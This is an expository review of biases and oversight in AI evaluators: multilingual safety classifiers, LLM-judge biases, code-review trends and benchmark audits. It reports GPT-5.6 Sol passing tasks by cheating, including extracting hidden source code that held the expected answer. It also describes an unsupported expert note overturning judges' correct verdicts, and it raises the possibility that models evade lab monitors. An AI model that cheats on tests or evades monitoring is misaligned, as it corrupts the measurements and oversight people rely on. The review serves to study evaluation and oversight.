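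Bias can also depend on how a text signals someone's identity. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared users who stated their race with users who wrote their request in dialect. Two open models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black, but almost never refused when the request was in African American English. The study measured chatbot refusals rather than classifier labels, but it shows why a test with one signal may not predict the result with another.

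The usual test for a judge that compares two answers is to swap their order. If the verdict changes, the quality of the answers can't be the reason, but chance could be, since some judges give different verdicts on identical inputs. Researchers therefore also count how often the first answer wins.

Researchers can also compare error rates between groups of texts, such as replies in different languages or comments about different minorities, but this requires human labels for each group. Comparing how often the evaluator flags each group doesn't need these labels. However, a classifier that flags texts at random would pass that test, and a good classifier can fail it if harmful content is more common in one of the groups.

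Small samples can make a classifier look biased between languages when its true error rates are equal. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, simulated a classifier with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 test cases per language, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance alone. With 400 cases per language, the average gap was still 4.6 points.

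### Dialect, language and topic bias in classifiers

Early studies found that classifiers penalised ordinary writing. According to Sabadin and colleagues, Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that toxicity classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The classifiers had learned this partly from human labels. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them its likely dialect. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that AI-text detectors often misclassified essays by non-native English writers as AI-written.

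Current safety classifiers make very different errors in different languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, using public sets of short test messages. The harmless messages resemble hate speech, for example by quoting it to oppose it. The hateful ones contain no slurs, profanity or explicit insults. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, a multilingual classifier released in 2025. "Harmful" is the positive label here and in the rest of the discussion of classifiers.

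| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hateful missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Polish | 31% | 19% | 64% | 3% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Qwen3Guard's false-alarm rates varied no more between languages than chance would produce, but its miss rates varied widely. Both classifiers had their lowest false-alarm rate in Hindi and also missed the most hate there. An auditor who counted only false alarms would have concluded that the classifiers treated Hindi speakers best.

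The gap between languages was wider for the larger model. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well each system ranked hateful messages above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In nine of the languages, the average AUROC rose from 0.65 for the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54.

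These rates come from deliberately difficult messages, so they would be lower in ordinary traffic. Both classifiers were also designed to apply a broad safety policy to conversations with language models, not to moderate hate speech. The three researchers have ties to a company that develops a rival approach to detecting harm, although they didn't test its products. The large differences between languages are harder to dismiss, because each classifier was tested on the same kinds of message in every language.

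A filter can wrongly flag more harmless requests in a dialect than in the standard language, or it can miss more harmful ones. NSFW-T wrongly flagged 16% of harmless image requests in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English, but only 8% in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service had almost no false alarms in any dialect, but it caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Kim and colleagues found a larger drop in German, from 31.9% in the standard language to 24.1% in Bavarian. A developer who responded to the early studies by making every filter more lenient with dialect would make OpenAI's service miss even more harmful requests.

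*ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) cites evidence that filters trained on standard written Arabic miss harmful content in regional dialects. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of safety classifiers scored highest on the English version.

English isn't always the safest language, though. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested how readily 61 configurations of commercial models answered harmful requests. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. This study, too, measured refusals, so it is weak evidence about classifiers, but it is a reason to test each language instead of assuming a ranking.

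The subject of a text can also affect its label. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared how often four commercial moderation services flagged comments about different groups. The gaps in flagging rates were largest for sexual orientation, and OpenAI's service had the largest gaps overall. The test used an older version of OpenAI's service. It also didn't compare error rates, so the gaps may partly reflect real differences between the comments.

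*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of three safety classifiers correlated with those of a blocklist of sexual vocabulary, which removes any text containing a listed term. Earlier research found that such lists suppress writing by sex educators and queer people. The smallest Qwen3Guard model also wrongly flagged about 65% of messages that quoted or mentioned hate speech in order to reject it.

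### Position, length and self-preference bias in LLM judges

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had judges compare pairs of similar answers in both orders. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran a larger test with 650 questions and six answers to each. Their easy pairs came from models of very different ability, and their hard pairs from a single model. The table shows how often the verdict changed when the order did.

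| Judge | Easy pairs | Similar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 (2023) | – | 76% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | – | 35% |
| GPT-5-Chat (2025) | 14% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 7% | 25% |
| People (2025) | 15% | 33% |

The two studies used different questions and answers, so the table doesn't measure progress from 2023 to 2025. It shows that a judge from 2025 could be fairly stable on easy pairs and unstable on close ones. Developers often need verdicts on close pairs, for example when they train a model by comparing several of its own answers. The figures include random changes of verdict as well as those caused by the order of the answers. The human figures also include disagreement between people, because a different person judged each order.

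A developer can reduce the effect of position by asking the judge twice, once in each order, and declaring a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgments and leaves many close pairs undecided. Feng's team also had judges write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers. This reduced inconsistency by 16%, which suggests that judges sometimes change their standards from one pair to the next.

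Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues tested it with 23 answers that contained numbered lists, padding each answer by inserting a rephrased copy of the list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Evidence from the more recent Rwandan health study is less direct, because the longer answers that some judges favored may also have contained more useful information.

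Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, or those of closely related models. In 2023, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers, and Zheng's team concluded that they had too little data to establish the bias. In the Rwandan study, some newer judges favored related models, but less than the clinicians favored each other.

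Using a judge from another company removes only the judge's preference for its own model family. The judge may still prefer machine writing in general, which might explain why LitReview Arena's judge ranked human drafts so low.

A judge can also make the same error every time, which neither repeating nor swapping would reveal. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two models score 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, and Llama's were 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The judges were small and the answers came from GPT-2, a very old model, so newer judges may do much better, but they still need to be compared with human ratings.

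### A false note can overturn a correct verdict

An agentic judge can run code, open files or query a database before deciding whether an AI agent completed its task. That should make it harder to mislead. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested this with four judges and five sets of tasks, which included database work and software repairs. Separate automatic checks established whether each task had succeeded. The experiment worked as follows:

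1. The judge evaluated each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict.
2. They added a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note gave no evidence.
3. The judge evaluated the task another three times with the note in its instructions.
4. The researchers counted how many of its correct verdicts had become wrong.

The false note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. In one case, the agent had moved 200 rows to a new database. The judge opened the database and confirmed that all 200 were there, but then failed the agent because the expert had supposedly failed it.

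A panel of three models classified how each judge had gone wrong. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.7, was also one of the judges being tested. In 67% of the harmful reversals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those by Opus 4.7, the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before adopting the note's verdict. Two smaller open models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2). It doesn't prove that investigation made them more suggestible, since difficult tasks could cause both longer investigations and more changed verdicts.

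Confident statements had more effect than tentative ones, and a claim attributed to an expert had more effect than one attributed to another LLM judge. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work reversed about 10% of correct verdicts. Notes that wrongly reported failure usually did more damage than notes that wrongly reported success.

A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced helpful ones. When the judge was wrong and the note was right, the judge corrected its verdict 30% of the time without the warning and 12% of the time with it. At these rates, the warning would improve accuracy if fewer than about 42% of the notes that contradict the judge are right, because it would then prevent more harmful reversals than helpful ones. Notes from a good human reviewer could easily be more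 reliable than that, so a blanket warning might do more harm than good.

A second model is therefore not an independent check if its prompt includes the first one's verdict. Hiding the verdict solves only part of the problem, because two models can have the same weakness. All three safety classifiers in the language test were close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi, so using PolyGuard to check Qwen3Guard in those languages would add little. The version of PolyGuard in the test was also based on a Qwen model.

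Shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of harmful outputs. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.60, as Shi and colleagues found for Sonnet and Gemini on other safety tasks, both will miss 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.09, or 6.4%. With the correlation of 0.41 they found between people and models, a person and a judge who each missed 10% would both miss 4.7%.

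### How bias survives human review

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 harmless outputs in each of two dialects, A and B. It wrongly flags 2% of those in A and 10% of those in B. Reviewers then check every flag and clear 80% of the false alarms in each dialect.

| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 100 |
| Cleared by reviewers | 16 | 80 |
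| Still blocked | 4 | 20 |

Review has helped both groups and reduced the difference between them from 80 blocked outputs to 16. But people who use dialect B are still five times as likely as people who use dialect A to have a harmless output blocked, even though the reviewers were equally accurate in both dialects. To close the gap, reviewers would have to clear 96% of the false alarms in B while still clearing 80% in A.

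Reviewers may also be less accurate in a dialect they don't know. If they cleared only 60% of the false alarms in B, 40 harmless outputs would stay blocked there, ten times as many as in A. Regular reviewers might also pick up the classifier's bias, as people did in the tissue-classification experiments.

A classifier can also miss more harmful outputs from one group than from another. Suppose each dialect also has 50 harmful outputs, and the classifier catches 90% of them in A and 60% in B. It misses five in A (about 0.5% of unflagged outputs) and 20 in B (about 2.2%). A developer can discover the difference only by having people rate unflagged outputs in both dialects.

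### Sampling, thresholds and retraining

Sampling each group separately would reveal that difference, but it takes many ratings. At the rates in the example, a developer would need to rate about 750 unflagged outputs in each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Larger gaps need fewer ratings. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the error rate is 10% in most languages, about 200 cases per language are enough to detect one with a rate of 20%, and about 800 to detect one with a rate of 15%. Harmless and harmful cases each require that many. The developer must also know which group each output belongs to. Language is usually easy to identify, but sorting by dialect may require another classifier, which could itself be biased.

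Setting a separate threshold for each group can correct a classifier that gives one group consistently higher scores. A toxicity classifier in the language test gave harmless messages a typical score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With a threshold of 0.5 for both languages, it wrongly flagged many more messages from Portuguese speakers. A higher threshold for Portuguese would reduce these false alarms.

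A new threshold can't help a classifier tell harmful content from harmless content, however. That toxicity classifier ranked hateful messages above harmless ones only slightly better than chance in every language, so fewer false alarms would mean more missed hate. PolyGuard separated the two much better in English (AUROC 0.87) than in Arabic (0.59). If its scores for harmful and harmless messages followed bell curves of equal width, thresholds that flagged 2% of harmless messages in each language would catch about 32% of hateful ones in English but only 4% in Arabic, so the equal false-alarm rates would hide a large difference in protection.

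A threshold change that improves fairness for one classifier can worsen it for another. Achara and Chhabra found both effects when they raised the threshold for commercial services from 0.5 to 0.7. A developer therefore needs labelled examples from each group to choose thresholds, and additional examples to check the result.

Better training data can improve the ranking itself. When Kim and colleagues trained a filter only on standard English, its accuracy in the worst-served group averaged 68%. When they trained it on equal amounts of all six varieties, that accuracy was almost perfect. The gap nearly disappeared even when dialect made up only 1% of the training data. Text from real speakers would be a harder test, because the same model wrote the dialect examples for both training and testing. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports a classifier trained on English and ten Indian languages, with F1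 scores of 0.891 in English and 0.879 on average in the others. These scores are evidence that large gaps aren't inevitable, although they come from the project's own test.

### Reviewers who know the language, and mixed panels

Native speakers were much better than classifiers at judging the difficult messages in the language test. Individual native speakers had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in romanised Hindi, while none of the three safety classifiers had an AUROC above 0.59 in either language. The two measures are equal for yes-or-no decisions. Sap's experiment suggests that reviewers are less likely to mistake dialect for abuse if they know they are reading dialect.

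Even French speakers scored only 0.70, because they judged 55% of the supposedly harmless messages hateful. Either they or the test's official labels may have been wrong. Ratings also vary with personal beliefs. According to Sabadin and colleagues, a 2022 study by Sap and others found that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A developer should therefore have several people from the relevant community rate each disputed case, and record their disagreements.

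Those reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged messages, because a classifier whose ranking is close to chance can't pick out the ones that need human attention.

Mixed panels of judges can cancel out some individual quirks. Feng and colleagues combined the verdicts of three weaker models and found that the panel was slightly more consistent than the best of the three. Its rate of inconsistent verdicts was 11.6% on easy pairs, compared with 13.3% for the best single model, and 40.0% on hard pairs, compared with 41.5%. A panel of three stronger models improved even less on hard pairs, from 25.0% to 24.5%. These figures measure consistency, so they don't show that the panels were more often right.

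Having copies of one model debate each other usually made their judgments less consistent. With a small Qwen model, inconsistency on hard pairs rose from 39% to 65%. A larger Qwen model became more consistent on hard pairs but less consistent on easy ones.

The choice of models for a panel matters more than their number. In the audit of safety classifiers for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Qwen3Guard and another classifier, MD-Judge, agreed substantially (kappa 0.60), while Llama Guard agreed less with either. Adding Llama Guard to Qwen3Guard would therefore produce more disagreements for people to examine than adding MD-Judge. The audit doesn't show which classifier was right in those cases. A panel also can't flag a problem that all its models miss, as happened with demographic bias in the Rwandan study.

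## Oversight of evaluators in use: interviews, audits and public records

In most of the experiments and bias tests described so far, raters had a fixed task and fixed criteria. People who oversee evaluators in daily use often have neither. They decide what counts as a good output while reading outputs, and have to choose which of the evaluator's verdicts to check. Interviews, audits and company records show how they make these choices, but seldom how many errors they miss.

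### Criteria change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners build automated checks with a tool called EvalGen. The tool works in four steps:

1. A language model proposes criteria, and the user edits them or adds others.
2. The model writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge.
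3. While the checks run, the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad.
4. For each criterion, the tool keeps the check that best matches the user's marks.

The outputs came from a model asked to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes and spoke their thoughts aloud.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

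Grades can hide the drift. One participant twice marked an output bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier marks. Two others had a rule against hashtags but meant different things by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike in the output at all, while the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, code that looked for the symbol. It matched the second person's grades but not the first's, and further grading wouldn't have helped, because every candidate check was based on the same misreading.

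A study of nine people in short sessions can't show how common drift is, or whether it stops after a few hours. Shankar and colleagues doubt that it stops, because participants changed their criteria in response to the particular outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different ones. It is also unclear whether drift improves the criteria. A person who relaxes "all" to "most" may have realised that the first rule was unreasonable, or may just have got used to the model's mistakes, and the grades would look the same in both cases.

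In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight practitioners at a large technology company while they set up an LLM judge to compare headlines from several models. Participants had to write their criteria before they saw any headlines, which made the task hard for one of them. Another found it hard to "figure out what it means for a title to be good". Participants tended to start with accuracy and think about style later. They also said their priorities shift during a project, from showing that an idea works to monitoring a finished product.

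Pan and colleagues recommend refining the criteria on a small, representative sample before running the judge on everything. This is sensible, since each change of criteria would otherwise mean rerunning the judge on everything, but they didn't test whether it produces a better judge. Their study used only one dataset of ten examples. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners from a wider range of fields, including healthcare, law and education. It describes people who build products on existing models as having to assess qualities that depend on context and are often hard to define. Drift seems most likely under these conditions.

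Some evidence suggests that automated checks work better when people help choose the criteria. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen, which used criteria chosen by people, with a fully automated tool. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automated tool's nine checks caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical calls, both tools caught 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen used fewer checks. The researchers chose the criteria and graded the outputs themselves, which may have favoured their own tool.

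### Old reference ratings under new criteria

Drift can make a set of reference ratings misleading even if every rating was correct at the time. Suppose people rated 200 outputs under the rule that all entries must be proper nouns, and passed 120. The team then relaxed the rule to require only that most entries be proper nouns, under which 150 of them would pass. A judge that applies the new rule perfectly will agree with the old ratings on only 170 outputs, or 85%, while a judge that still applies the old rule perfectly will agree on all 200. A developer who chose between them by agreement would pick the wrong one, and the statistical corrections described earlier would give a pass rate of 60% instead of 75%.

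The team doesn't always have to re-rate every output. If it has only loosened a rule, outputs that passed before will still pass, so people need to re-rate only the 80 failures. If it has tightened or added a rule, the old failures still fail, so people need to re-rate only the 120 passes. This works only if the team knows which version of the criteria each rating used. With several criteria, it also helps to store a separate mark for each, because a single "bad" doesn't show which rule the output broke. The people who re-rate shouldn't see the old mark, which could anchor them.

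Some ratings are less stable than others, even when the rules stay the same. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a second round of rating on 50 of the 100 items in a reference set, by someone who couldn't see the original labels. Agreement between the rounds, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for helpfulness, 0.62 for factual accuracy and 0.51 for whether the answer was a suitable length. (The helpfulness figure includes partial credit for near misses, which may inflate it.) Many disagreements about accuracy concerned omissions, which only one round treated as factual errors. A sentence in the guidelines could settle whether omissions count. A team with little time could re-rate a small sample on every criterion, then concentrate on the criteria with the lowest agreement.

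Revising the rubric also doesn't guarantee that the judge will follow it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026; not the similarly titled 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues) reports a test on 1,000 conversations from the medical benchmark HealthBench. The researchers used a small model to reverse the meaning of each criterion and left the conversation and answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria should have reversed its verdict every time, but verdicts reversed for only 16.8% of the pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from Llama. Some of the reversed criteria may have been faulty, but the researchers checked them by hand, and the shortfall is very large.

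*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) finds that a rubric's content affects a judge's strictness more than the rubric's presentation, the rule for combining marks or the choice of judge model. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but both could be true, since a judge might become stricter when a rubric is more demanding and still miss a change in the meaning of one line. After revising a rubric, a developer can check whether the judge has missed a change by testing it on a few outputs whose correct verdict is now different.

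Some developers let a language model revise the rubric. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* warns that if the model grades outputs from its own family, the rubric can absorb that family's standard, even if nothing in the process rewards this. This is worse than human drift in one respect, because the standard can change without any person agreeing to it. The paper proposes tests for accepting or rejecting individual edits, so developers don't have to freeze the whole rubric.

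### Fact lists written by experts

One way to limit a judge's discretion is the design, mentioned earlier, in which an expert lists the facts that a good answer must contain and a language model checks for them. For a patient who asks about taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, it might work like this:

1. A pharmacist writes the list. The answer must say that the combination raises the risk of bleeding, that the patient should speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking it, and that signs of bleeding need urgent attention.
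2. A language model looks for each fact in the answer. It marks the fact as present, absent or contradicted, and quotes the passage it relied on.
3. A program combines the marks by a fixed rule. It might fail any answer that contradicts a fact or omits the bleeding risk.
4. A reviewer checks a sample of the marks against the quoted passages, and reads some whole answers for problems that aren't on the list.

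The expert gives a judgement before the model produces a verdict, so the verdict can't anchor the expert. The reviewer's task is also easier than scoring a whole answer, because deciding whether a sentence mentions bleeding takes only seconds.

The evidence for this design is encouraging but indirect. In the EuroExec study, checklists helped the experts agree with each other but barely improved the judge's agreement with them. HealthBench reported close agreement, but its case-specific criteria are only one possible reason for it.

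*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports substantial agreement between judge models on 1,306 marks (kappas of 0.75 and 0.84 for two of the pairs). Its developers attribute this to criteria that each cover one point and make sense on their own, but they don't compare these criteria with vaguer ones. Agreement between the models also doesn't show that their marks are correct.

The reversed HealthBench criteria are a warning because they came from the kind of case-specific rubric that is supposed to make judging easy. A judge that keeps its verdict when a criterion is reversed isn't matching the criterion to the text. Requiring a quoted passage for each mark would make such failures easier to spot, although none of these studies tested that.

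Drift affects fact lists too. An expert who writes the list before seeing any answers will omit faults that only the answers reveal, such as a confident but invented dose. The expert could write a first version, read 20 or so answers and then revise it. That number comes from one of Shankar's participants, who thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first. Answers already marked would need marking again on the new items, but the model can do most of the re-marking.

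### The audits of SWE-bench tests

Software tests apply a fixed standard, but the people who write them can set the wrong one. OpenAI has had engineers check the tests behind two leading coding benchmarks, in separate reviews. Both benchmarks take their tasks from real software projects, and the model never sees the tests its solution must pass.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 existing tasks and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team verified any problem they found.

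They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution might not share. One required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features or fixes that the description left out, as in a task that described one bug while its tests covered three. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI's summary attributes the full 59.4% to tests that reject correct solutions, but the broader wording in its detailed account is safer, because it attributes the figure to flaws in the tests, the description or both.

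The second audit, described in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running tests and inspecting files, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five trained engineers reviewed each task. They judged it themselves before seeing the automated analysis, which limits anchoring, and escalated disagreements.

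| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks audited | 138 | 286 |
| Why these tasks | o3 often failed them | A filter flagged them |
| Judged flawed | 82 | 200 (agents and researcher) or 249 (engineers) |
| Share of audited tasks | 59% | 70% or 87% |
| Share of the whole benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |

The published rates of 59.4% for Verified and about 30% for Pro don't show that Pro is the better benchmark, because the first is a share of the audited tasks and the second is a share of the whole benchmark. The last row gives both rates as shares of the whole benchmark, but this assumes that every unaudited task is sound.

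That assumption is doubtful for both benchmarks. If 10% of the 445 tasks that the filter passed on Pro were also broken, the total would rise by about six percentage points. On Verified, choosing tasks that a model failed was an efficient way to find overly strict tests, which cause failures, but a poor way to find overly lenient ones, which a model is likely to pass. It may also have missed some strict tests, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass a test that would reject other correct solutions. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the benchmark's solutions in training, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

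A model can also pass a task that reviewers judged broken. The best model on Pro had scored 80.3%, so it failed about 144 tasks. Even if all of those were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent-assisted review rejected, and at least 105 of the engineers' 249. Lenient tests explain some of this. The engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so nobody can correct a published score just by adding them back.

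The two reviews differed by 49 tasks, although they examined the same 286. OpenAI takes the gap as a sign that the agents were conservative. The engineers could also have been too severe, and the audit can't rule that out because the engineers received only tasks that the filter had flagged. Mixing in a few dozen random unflagged tasks, without labeling them, would have shown how often the filter missed a fault and how often engineers called an ordinary task broken.

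*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, in which 15 to 24% of tasks were judged unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too strict. Auditing every task avoids selection bias. But this audit counted a narrower class of faults than OpenAI's did, so its lower figure doesn't contradict OpenAI's.

### How METR scored cheating

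Reviewers can agree about what an AI system did and still have to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem in June when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol passed some tasks by cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

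METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, four failures and three cheats. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 60% if they count as successes and 43% if the evaluator discards them. Only counting cheats as successes puts the task within the model's time horizon. Across many long tasks, such differences can change the time horizon estimate substantially.

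Counting cheats as failures measures what the model achieves without cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes measures how often the model can pass by any means. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

The choice also affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A reader who saw only "over 270 hours" would draw a very different conclusion. METR published all three estimates and called none of them robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

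The result depends on detection as much as on the rule, because any cheat that METR failed to notice counted as a success in every row of the table. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the result also depends partly on choices people made before the model started work.

### Code review at one company

Audits cover a benchmark once, but a company may have to review thousands of new outputs every week. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Its developers submit each code change as a pull request, which colleagues normally check before merging. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

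By April 2026, the company had roughly reached the goal, and about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-written work. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

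People did more reviewing, although these percentages make it look like less. The table combines the percentages with the growth in volume, scaled to 100 pull requests in early 2025. Its figures are approximate because the percentages and volumes may not cover exactly the same months.

| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 310 |
| With human review | 89 | 211 |
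| With a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number without any human review grew ninefold, so a manager who tracked only the amount of reviewing would have seen steady improvement.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These tests are weak because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and problems may take longer to surface when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues note that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company may also have used AI for safer changes.

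The records can't show whether the automated reviewer did its job well. To find out, the company could have had experienced engineers carefully review a random sample of changes that only the AI had checked. The records also don't show whether a silent approval was careful or careless. Seeded errors of the kind described earlier would help tell the two apart.

The study covered a single company with unlimited AI budgets, and although human review fell over time, the study did not isolate the cause. It is still a clear example of how oversight can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review.

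### What platforms and laboratories disclose

The largest public records of automated decisions come from online platforms. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to publish regular reports on content moderation. Each report must describe the platform's automated tools and their safeguards, and give indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. It must also state how many users complained about decisions and how often the platform reversed them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months, break down the accuracy figures by official EU language and describe their human moderators' language skills. These reports mostly concern posts by people, but classifiers of the same kinds also screen AI outputs.

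The Act doesn't say how a platform should measure accuracy, and reversals on appeal are a poor substitute for an error rate. Suppose a classifier removes 10,000 posts, users appeal against 500 of the removals, and reviewers, who make no mistakes, restore 250. Half of the appeals succeeded, but only 2.5% of the removals are known to be wrong. The true error rate is 2.5% if everyone with a good case appealed, and 50% if the people who didn't appeal had equally good cases. The platform can't tell from complaint figures which is closer, or how many harmful posts the classifier left up. It could estimate the error rate from a random sample of removed posts, and the number of harmful posts missed from a random sample of those left up.

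AI developers have no such general duty to report on their automated graders, so what they disclose varies. *SWE Atlas* used 200 gradings to compare its three judge models with people. If a judge and the people agreed on 95% of 200 independent gradings, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 91% to 97%. *SWE Atlas* also reports that one judge, run five times on the same answers, gave the same mark every time on 99.2% of items, which measures only consistency.

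*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) explains why people needed to check the final labels from its automated judges, which combine several small decisions into each label. Checking the small decisions separately could make the judges look more reliable than they are. If a label depends on three decisions that are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 86% of the time. The researchers therefore had four people and two AI models rate the final labels, and reported the judges' agreement with the people separately. One of the four people was the paper's first author and the others were volunteers, so outside experts would have been a stronger check.

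Laboratories also use automated monitors to look for misbehaviour by their own models. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring of internal use had picked up incidents and that OpenAI had shared them. But it warned that if later models showed much less misbehaviour, the reason might be that they had become better at avoiding detection. A list of detected incidents can't settle this because it omits any that the monitor missed, just as a queue of flagged outputs omits those a classifier missed. METR says outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

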